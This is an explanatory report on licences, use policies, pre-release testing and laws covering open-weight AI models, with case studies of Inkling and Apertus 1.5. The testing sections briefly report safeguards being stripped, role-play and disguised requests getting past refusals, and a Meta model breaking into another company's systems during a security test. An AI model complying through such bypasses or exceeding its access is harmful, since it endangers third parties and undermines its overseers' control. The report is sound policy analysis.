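An acceptable-use policy lists what a developer forbids people to do with a model. One example covers Inkling, a model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids, among much else, helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, creating malicious code, generating sexual content involving minors, impersonating real people and giving unlicensed medical advice. It also forbids removing the model's safeguards to do any of these things. The policy applies to modified versions of the model, and the company can change it at any time.

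Only 21.2% of the models that Chae and colleagues examined came with such a policy. They did not count Qwen's policy because Qwen's model cards and licences did not mention it, so a user could easily download a Qwen model without learning that the policy existed. Counting Qwen models, which made up another 19.2% of the sample, would nearly double the share.

American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew about them or should have noticed them. The developer also has to find out about a violation before it can enforce its terms. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close an account, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies.

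Some developers put the restrictions in the licence itself. Researchers proposed licences of this kind, often called Responsible AI Licenses or RAIL, in 2018. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traced their spread. The language model BLOOM had such a licence, which forbade using the model to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether someone would commit a crime. The image generator Stable Diffusion and Meta's Llama 2 also had licences that restricted use.

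RAIL licences covered 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 24%, or 41,700 models, by January 2024. Much of this growth probably came from people adapting Stable Diffusion and keeping its licence, since image generators were the most common type of model under these licences. RAIL ranked only fourth among licence types by downloads.

McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had chosen restrictive licences. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. Some found it difficult to write a licence, and one said their team lacked the expertise and resources. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but their details differed. The researchers recommended standard clauses that developers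 could adapt to fields such as medicine, so that users would not have to study a new licence for every model.

### Why open-source licences conflict with use restrictions

Most developers use ordinary open-source licences instead. In the sample of 500, 61.4% of models had a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people do almost anything with the licensed work.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that decides which licences count as open source, requires a licence to permit use in every field of activity. A licence that forbids military or medical uses therefore cannot be open source, even if the restriction is sensible. This rule may make less sense for a model that could help someone plan an attack than it did for a program that reads log files, but it is central to what open-source developers mean by "open source".

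A developer who publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a separate use policy gives users two inconsistent sets of terms. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, modify and share the work, and its conditions for sharing do not include following a separate policy. People can receive a copy without accepting the licence. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy.

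Even a purpose-written licence may have weak legal foundations. Open-source licences work because the author owns the copyright in a work and can set conditions for using it. Copyright generally requires a human author, but software produces a model's parameters during training, so courts may decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. The question is unsettled, but if courts do decide that, a developer would have to rely on a contract, which generally binds only people who have agreed to it.

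### What happens to licence terms downstream

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of about 320,000 derivative models with those of their parents. About 85% of the derivatives had the same licence as their parent. When the licence changed, it usually became more open. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models restricts their use and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass the terms on, but people who replaced it chose Apache 2.0 or MIT most often. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of a lawsuit.

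Developers drop many more licence terms when they build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) linked models to about 136,000 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the links it could classify (128,568 of 362,424), the project's licence conflicted with the model's, almost always because the project had dropped restrictive terms. Only 0.4% of projects using a model with an AI-specific licence kept that kind of licence.

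The 35.5% figure depends on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues interpret AI-specific licences as requiring an application to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. When they instead used a European Commission compatibility table, which was not designed for AI licences, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of links. Some programmers may have meant their MIT licence to cover only their own code. They would still have needed to tell users about the model's restrictions, and few seem to have done so.

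Carelessness probably explains more of this than opposition to the restrictions. Developers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for the application. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that developers also neglect the much lighter demands of permissive licences. MIT and Apache 2.0 require people who redistribute a work to include the licence text and keep copyright notices. Of 4,077 models with permissive labels, 95.8% lacked the full text of the licence, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications using the models that had both, only 5.75% kept the notice.

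Among the GitHub applications in the same audit, 74.2% had both items. AI developers have adopted open-source labels without the habits that programmers developed around them. If people don't even keep a text file that takes no effort to keep and restricts nobody, a use policy has little chance of staying with a model through several rounds of copying.

### Gated downloads and platform rules

A gated download requires people to accept terms, and sometimes give their contact details, before they can get a model. This gives the developer a record that the user saw the policy, which a link at the bottom of a page does not. But the gate can't stop people from sharing the model once they have downloaded it. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted it publicly within about a week.

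Hosting platforms also have rules on what people may upload. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive message board. A platform can block a model without suing anyone or proving that a contract exists, so its rules are easier to enforce than a developer's. However, it cannot block copies that people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere.

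### Testing before release

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, and other people can remove its safeguards. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests therefore reveal little about what a determined person could do with it later. For this reason, some developers also test what a model can do without its safeguards.

OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biology. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which people could already download, did about as well. OpenAI could take this as reassurance that its release added little risk, but it also meant open models had nearly caught up with closed ones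 in a dangerous field.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that there are no agreed risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the framework as an attempt at a shared convention. It recommends acting on warning signs earlier than a closed developer would, because the developer of an open model has little control over it after release.

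Test results also apply only to the model that the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that people modify open models and upload the new versions, which the original evaluation does not cover. Some modifications weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues add that if the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix helps only those downstream developers who install it.

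### Staged release

Staged release gives developers a chance to learn from how a model is used before they lose control of it. OpenAI popularised the practice in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it published in four sizes between February and November while it watched for misuse. More recent proposals expand the type of access in stages, rather than the model's size. A developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then letting people use the model online, and releasing the weights last.

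Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar process. First a small group uses the model on the company's servers, then the public does, under monitoring. Customers can also fine-tune it there, which gives them much of the benefit of open weights while the company can still cut off access. The company releases the weights last, if at all. It compares the early stages to coordinated disclosure in security, because they give defenders time to prepare before attackers have the same tool.

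The comparison is useful, but a software company normally knows when it has fixed a flaw. Thinking Machines admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or how to measure whether society is ready. Until someone does, each developer decides when to move on, and commercial pressure usually favours moving sooner.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model accepts text, images and sound, and has 975 billion parameters. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, so few hobbyists can run it at home, though they can rent the hardware or use a hosted copy.

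The company tested Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, in three ways:

- Internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and hacking, a broad set of harmful requests, and prompts in 17 languages that mixed text, images and audio.
- Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage.
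- In the worst-case tests, the company made versions that complied with harmful requests and measured what they could do in the same dangerous fields.

The company's criterion for releasing Inkling's weights was whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that they probably would not. Even without safeguards, the models gave no new help with weapons or hacking, and people could already download models at least as capable in those areas. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

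This criterion makes sense for a single release, since holding back a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. It works less well if every developer uses it. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any developer violating the criterion. Thinking Machines set no numerical threshold for "material", and it accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the most capable ones.

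Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) discloses that the model sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play. It advises developers to add their own filters and monitoring, which leaves much of the safety work to whoever deploys the model, as open-source licences do. In *Inkling* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs, and found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data.

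Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the model's release date as 30 July, about two weeks after the larger model's.

### Users who reject the restrictions

Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0 but also published its acceptable-use policy. Within days, a user called Araki pointed out the conflict on the model's Hugging Face discussion board and asked for clarification. Araki argued that the policy covered the weights and would have to accompany every fine-tuned version. Araki wanted Thinking Machines either to flag the extra terms clearly, for example in a notice file, or to drop the Apache label. As things stood, Araki wrote, the model was "obviously out of sync from being a FOSS project" (free and open-source software).

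Another user, xlr8harder, acted on a similar view by uploading a copy, *Inkling*, labelled an "Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror". In a notice, xlr8harder states that the copy carries "no additional acceptable-use, field-of-use, or redistribution restrictions" from its operator, and that Thinking Machines' policy is neither part of the Apache licence nor a condition of using the copy. xlr8harder also added the full licence text, which the company's own repository had lacked, and so followed the open-source convention more carefully than the company had.

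The notice leaves open whether someone who also dealt directly with the company agreed to its policy. Someone who got the model only from the mirror has a good argument that they did not. The page showed just 25 downloads in the previous month, so this copy probably made little practical difference, but anyone else could make another.

Both users argued that a developer who chooses an open-source licence should not take back part of the permission in another document. Neither argued for harmful uses. The Open Source Initiative defends the same principle more generally. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) calls for AI that people can use, study, modify and share "without restriction", and for developers to publish their training code and either the data or a detailed account of it, as well as the weights. Developers have been moving away from publishing training data.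 Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Companies that host Inkling can add further terms. NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* (2026) applies NVIDIA's own open-model agreement to use of the model, but also cites Apache 2.0 and links to the use policy. So the terms that seem to apply depend partly on where someone gets the model.

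### Apertus 1.5

Apertus comes from a group of Swiss public institutions led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Version 1.5, released in 2026, has two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group tested and released them.

| | Inkling | Apertus 1.5 |
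|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Use policy | Applies to anyone who downloads or uses the model, according to the company | Users accept it at a gated download, which records their assent |
| Training data | A general description | A public list of every dataset, all of them available |
| Intended values | A model specification | A published charter, with the methods used to train the smaller model to follow it |
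| What would stop the release | Material risk beyond existing open-weight models | A single risk that is both likely and severe |

The Apertus group manually reviewed every candidate for release, and a bad result could block the release. Reviewers checked whether the models were useful for weapons, hacking, child sexual abuse and disinformation, among other harms. Like Thinking Machines, the group tested versions without safeguards, and it also gave outside evaluators access to them. It did not publish its detailed criteria because they could help people with malicious aims, but it provides a report on request. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the review harder for the public to check than the rest of the project, which is unusually open.

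About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations also tried the models a month before release, separately from the safety review, to check whether they worked properly in practice. One company found that a wrong setting let the larger model make up the result of a tool it had called, and the group corrected it. Finding such a fault before release is especially valuable for an open model because the developer can't force anyone to update.

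The smaller model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests in a standard safety test, but with 31.5% of requests that people had disguised to get around its safeguards. Safety training also raised its refusals from 3.6% to 81.5% on a set of difficult requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless. Xu and colleagues concede that the main protection against malicious use is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". The models are fairly safe to release because they aren't very good at dangerous tasks, so a more capable successor would lose that protection.

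Gating the download gives the group stronger grounds to say that users agreed to its policy than a link alone would, and lets it send them updates. But the licence is still Apache 2.0, so someone could probably publish an unrestricted copy, as xlr8harder did with Inkling. The group also published a summary of the training data and a document on transparency and copyright policy, both prepared for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It describes only the second as voluntary, and does not claim that either one satisfies a legal duty.

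### A proposal to join the conventions together

Chae and colleagues want developers to treat model cards, use policies and licences as three layers of one system. Developers would use the card to record where the model came from, which other models influenced it and how it behaved under realistic misuse. A standard use policy would list prohibited uses. A revised Apache 2.0 licence would include that policy as an attachment, so that the two no longer conflicted.

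Chae and colleagues answer several objections, including that compulsory disclosures in other fields, such as privacy notices, often burden companies without helping anyone. They reply that the readers here are mostly developers, who understand technical documents better than ordinary consumers do. This argument is weaker for hobbyists who download a ready-made model, and the licence audits suggest that many developers don't read the terms either.

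Another objection is that developers write their own cards and can leave out bad news. Chae and colleagues think inconsistencies between the three documents would make omissions harder to hide, and they suggest outside audits and checks by platforms. Audits would probably help more than looking for inconsistencies, since a developer could easily omit the same failed test from all three documents.

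Enforcement is the hardest problem. Chae and colleagues accept that developers will rarely be able to detect violations or sue over them, and would rely more on consent screens, reports from users, badges for well-documented models, and platforms that remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Most of these measures depend on Hugging Face and its competitors, which would need staff to investigate complaints about millions of models.

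The revised licence would also no longer count as open source, so developers would lose a label that attracts users. People such as Araki and xlr8harder would have a clear reason to choose a different model. But they could no longer claim that the restrictions were missing from the licence, so the proposal would at least settle the argument over Inkling's terms.

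## What current law and pending bills ask of open-weight releases

The argument over Inkling's licence was about what a developer can demand of users, but legislators have focused more on developers' own duties. Most of their rules depend on how much computing was used to train a model or how much money its developer makes, whether or not the weights are public. As of December 2026, a hobbyist who adapts a model and uploads it has almost no duties under these laws. A company that publishes a very large model has many of the same duties as one that keeps its model private.

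### The open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much, so many models that run on a laptop count as general-purpose.

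According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A developer that releases the model as free and open-source has only the copyright and training-summary duties.

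The Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights and architecture already provides much of the transparency the Act is meant to secure, but reveals little about the training data. The law therefore gives developers credit for what they already publish by convention and imposes a duty on training data, where Longpre and colleagues found that the convention has weakened.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must also publish information on the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product. That amounts to a short model card, so a company that uploads weights with no explanation loses the exemption. Many models on Hugging Face have no card, though many of their uploaders probably don't need the exemption because the duties it lifts don't apply to them.

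### Which licences qualify

Under the guidelines, anyone must be able to get, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Research-only and non-commercial licences do not meet this requirement, nor do licences that require large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama 2 licence did for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer can still sell optional support or a premium version.

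The guidelines are less clear about use restrictions. One paragraph allows no limits on use except conditions about attribution and sharing under similar terms. A later paragraph also allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" that are proportionate to a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence that forbids weapons development would probably qualify, but BLOOM's ban on spreading verifiably false information might not.

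The European Commission is therefore more permissive than the Open Source Initiative, which rejects all such restrictions. A developer could adopt the revised Apache licence that Chae and colleagues propose and perhaps keep the European exemption, even though programmers would no longer consider the licence open source. Inkling is a harder case because its Apache licence qualifies by itself, but the Commission might also consider the separate use policy.

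Gated downloads are acceptable if the checks are reasonable safety measures and do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But the Commission treats a demand for personal data like a demand for payment, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. Recording who accepted a safety policy is probably acceptable, but also signing those people up for marketing is not.

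### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

The Act puts its duties on the "provider", normally whoever develops a model and releases it under their own name. Someone who modifies an existing model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission considers a change significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The computing used to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Someone who fine-tunes all of a model's parameters would therefore need about a third as much data as the original developer to use a third as much computing. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 5 trillion tokens. A hobbyist's large collection of 100 million tokens is one fifty-thousandth of that.

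If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for the largest class of models. A graphics card that sustained 10^14 operations a second would take more than ten years to reach even the lower limit. Anyone who crosses the limit has to document only the modification and its data, unless the original model was in the largest class, in which case they take on the full duties for such models.

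Merged models are harder to classify. The guidelines add together the computing used to train the models that went into a merge, so two models at 6 × 10^24 operations each would produce one above 10^25, even though a hobbyist can combine them quickly. But the merge itself uses hardly any computing, so it would not meet the one-third test. The Commission is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist over this, but the guidelines could be clearer.

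Most hobbyists can also argue that the AI Act's definition of making a model available doesn't cover them, because they have no business behind their uploads. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated text of the current Act, gives that definition as supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. Hobbyists can argue this even though the Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of putting a model on the market.

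If a foreign developer clearly excludes Europe from its licence and a company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small company can therefore end up with more responsibility than it expected.

### The documentation form and the model card

Developers that don't qualify for the exemption can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures published in July 2025. The Code includes a standard Model Documentation Form, which covers some of the same subjects as a model card but has different readers.

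| | Model card | Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | Anyone | Regulators on request; companies that build on the model get part of it |
| Main subjects | Uses, limits, bias and test results | Architecture, training data, computing, energy use, licence and permitted uses |
| If the developer leaves something out | Usually only its reputation suffers | It may be breaking the law |
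| After release | Updates are optional | The developer must keep it current |

The Code encourages developers to publish the form's contents but doesn't require it. A company could therefore satisfy regulators and still give the public a poor model card. The form also requires developers to share their acceptable-use policies with companies building on their models, but it doesn't require anyone to obey those policies.

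### Models above the systemic-risk threshold

The exemption from documentation ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer may also argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

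These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Careful developers already tested their models by convention, and the law makes this a requirement, though Thinking Machines and the Apertus group chose for themselves what result would stop a release.

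Protecting a model from theft makes little sense once anyone can download it, so the Code's security measures end when the developer publishes the weights. The Code also exempts a model from those measures if it is less capable than one that people can already download. This exemption resembles the test Thinking Machines applied to Inkling, and a series of releases could weaken it in the same way.

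The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Sorainen (2026), the Commission adopted on 20 July detailed rules for its investigations, including how it gets access to models.

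The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected developers to have already checked the thresholds and prepared their documents. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but an open-weight developer could only take down its own copy and ask others to do the same.

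### The European ban on sexual deepfake tools

A newer European rule bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists this as the ninth of nine banned practices, in force since 2 December 2026. The rule applies to AI systems of any size, meaning working products such as an image generator with its software. The AI Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption doesn't cover high-risk uses, transparency rules or banned practices.

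A developer breaks this rule by supplying a system intended for such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and that people could foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce them. This worried AlgorithmWatch (2026), which argued in April that open-source developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else gets around them.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly addresses that concern. Safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", so a developer has a good defence if someone retrained the model to remove its refusals. What a developer must do when it learns of misuse depends partly on how it distributed the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases. But a hobbyist who makes a version for "undressing" photographs and sells access to it would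 break the ban, even under an open licence.

In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours after notice to remove them, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Act doesn't require model developers to add safeguards.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A single graphics card at the speed mentioned above would need about 30,000 years to perform that many. The law counts only the computing that the developer itself used, so it doesn't cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's huge model.

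Every developer above that threshold must publish a short report with each new model on matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a general safety framework. Developers may put the report's contents in a model card. This is a fairly pure case of codification, since companies were already publishing such cards and the legislature made part of the content compulsory.

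SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include giving others a model to copy or modify, which describes an open release. But the framework has to explain how the company secures its weights only while they are unreleased, so the company may lawfully publish them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue figure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

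The revenue test works less well for open weights than for hosted models. A company that sells access usually earns more as more people use its model, but a start-up can give away a powerful model and earn very little. In California, that start-up would have to publish the short report and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, even if millions of people downloaded the model. The test does keep universities and volunteer groups out of the heavier duties, which is probably why legislators like it.

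### Federal review and the September accord

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity in early June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described it as a scaled-back version of stricter plans for overseeing the industry. The administration has since begun a voluntary review of advanced models before release, but has published little about it.

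According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up association, mainly against restrictions on Chinese models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test, but a planned successor would escape review because Meta intends to publish its weights.

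Reviewers can test an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did before releasing theirs, and so learn what the public is about to get. This is a stronger reply than MacCarthy's to the usual defence of the exclusion, that reviewing an open model is pointless when people can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes strip safeguards from closed models too, but a company can still close the account of someone who does it.

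The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate set of voluntary commitments, dates from 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The signers include Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, all of which have published weights. Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers have not signed.

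### Bills before Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have made the states' approach national. Companies with revenue above $500 million that develop the most powerful models would have had to publish safety plans and undergo an independent audit every six months. For three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop models, but they could still have regulated how the models are used.

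The draft's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day would have been far higher than the states' penalties. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the draft still gave no agency the power to block a release, so a developer could have published weights first and been audited later.

Newer proposals would let the government stop a model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which Congress has passed:

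- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

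The timing of a government decision matters more for open weights than for hosted models. A regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted model after release, but an order comes too late for open weights that people have already downloaded. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would therefore give the government real control over open releases, and would let it decide, instead of the developer, when a staged release moves to its last stage.

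Liability under the SAFE AI Act could be especially hard on open-weight developers because they can't monitor or shut down other people's copies. Much would depend on whether the law still treated a model as the original developer's after a stranger had modified it. Strict liability for every modified copy might end large open releases in the United States, while an exemption for all modified copies would leave victims of some accidents without a defendant who could compensate them.

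Approval requirements also raise a constitutional question, because American courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but thinks a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

### What export controls can reach

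Export controls restrict sending technology to foreigners, but they have generally not covered published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the export of some very advanced model weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rule covered closed weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

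Export controls are powerful while a company still holds a model's weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

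Nobody can do that to a model people have already downloaded. The government could bar American developers from publishing weights without a licence, or from letting foreigners download them. Just Security objects that developers would then have to check every user's identity, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy names two: platforms such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies whose servers run the models. Most people who download a model as large as Inkling would have to rent the hardware to run it, so a ban aimed at cloud companies could keep the largest models away from most ordinary users.

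A ban on a published model would do much less if the model fits on a home computer, and foreign governments can run their own servers. MacCarthy compares a ban with gun control, which can work even though some criminals keep their guns, but a gun is harder to copy than a model. A ban would mainly make the model inconvenient to use, which may be enough to stop a casual offender but not a well-funded one.

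### China's choice to allow open releases

The United States also has little direct power over Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open-weight models. China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A company that hosts a chatbot there must follow detailed security and censorship rules, but uploading weights for others to use abroad is much less regulated.

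Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop a release by legal or other means, so it must have found recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension, not a promise to keep models open.

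Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to end these releases, since the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. A serious threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems more likely to change officials' minds. Developers elsewhere who build on Chinese models therefore depend on a policy that Beijing could reverse without passing a law, though they would keep the models they already had.

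### Provisions, thresholds and conventions

| Provision | Who it binds | Threshold | Use of a community convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, open-source exemption | Developers of general-purpose models | Above about 10^23 operations, without systemic risk | Exempts developers who publish weights and basic documentation under an open licence |
| EU AI Act, copyright policy and training summary | The same developers, including open-source ones | Above about 10^23 operations | Sets a new rule |
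| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers of the most capable models | 10^25 operations, or designation | Codifies testing before release; no open-source exemption |
| EU AI Act, fine-tuning test | People who modify models | One third of the original's computing | Exempts nearly all hobbyists |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | None | Sets a new rule, with some allowance for open releases |
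| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Codifies part of the model card |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | $500 million in revenue | Codifies published safety frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Adds compulsory outside audits |
| US pre-release review (voluntary) | Companies that take part | Not public | Apparently leaves out open weights |
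| September accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Signature | Builds on internal safety teams and outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Frontier developers | Set by the bill | Would let the government block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (pending) | Developers of advanced models | Set by the bill | Would replace the developer's decision to release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | AI companies | Set by the draft | Would add government evaluators and liability |
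| US export controls | Exporters of controlled technology | Depends on the control | Generally leave published information alone |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Services offered to the public in China | None | Leave most open releases to developers and informal state control |

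## Do the earlier cases apply to open-weight models?

California has made part of the model card a legal duty, and the EU gives lighter duties to developers who already publish what open-source custom expects. People who want more laws like these can cite the older communities as precedent. They can argue that the people closest to a technology wrote workable safety rules before governments did, and that laws worked best when they used those rules, so legislators should build on the conventions of open-weight developers instead of starting again.

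The argument depends on five premises:

- Some body can speak for the people who practise the activity.
- Newcomers meet the norms before they can do harm.
- A single breach does bounded harm.
- Someone can see a breach and stop it.
- The people who write the norms do not mainly profit from weak ones.

Amateur radio and model rocketry come closest to meeting all five. Open-weight development is the furthest away, mainly because of its most capable models.

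| Community | A body speaks for practitioners | Newcomers meet the norms first | A breach does bounded harm | Someone can see and stop a breach | Rule-writers don't profit from weak rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model aviation | Partly; most drone owners never join | Yes, until drones made clubs unnecessary | Usually, but a collision with an airliner could kill many | At a club field, rarely elsewhere | Mostly; clubs could lose insurance and fields |
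| Amateur radio | Partly; most licensees are not League members | Yes, through the examination | Yes; interference ends with the transmission | Yes, though only the FCC can punish | Mostly; band plans favour established users |
| Model rocketry | Yes, with a vote on the fire code | Mostly, through certified motors | Yes | Yes; launches are visible and dealers control strong motors | Partly; the associations test products their members want |
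| DIY biology | No | In shared labs, not at home | Usually, because most work is low-risk | In shared labs and at DNA suppliers | Mostly |
| Security disclosure | No single body, but shared standards | Usually, though AI now finds flaws for beginners | Partly; a fix limits the damage | Publication is visible, secret use is not | Partly; companies gain from delay |
| Open-source software | Yes, several foundations | Not always; anyone can publish | Partly; a flaw can spread widely, but users want the fix | Often, because the code is public | Partly; companies gain from free code |
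| Open-weight models | No | No | For weak models only | Uploads are visible, private use is not | Often not |

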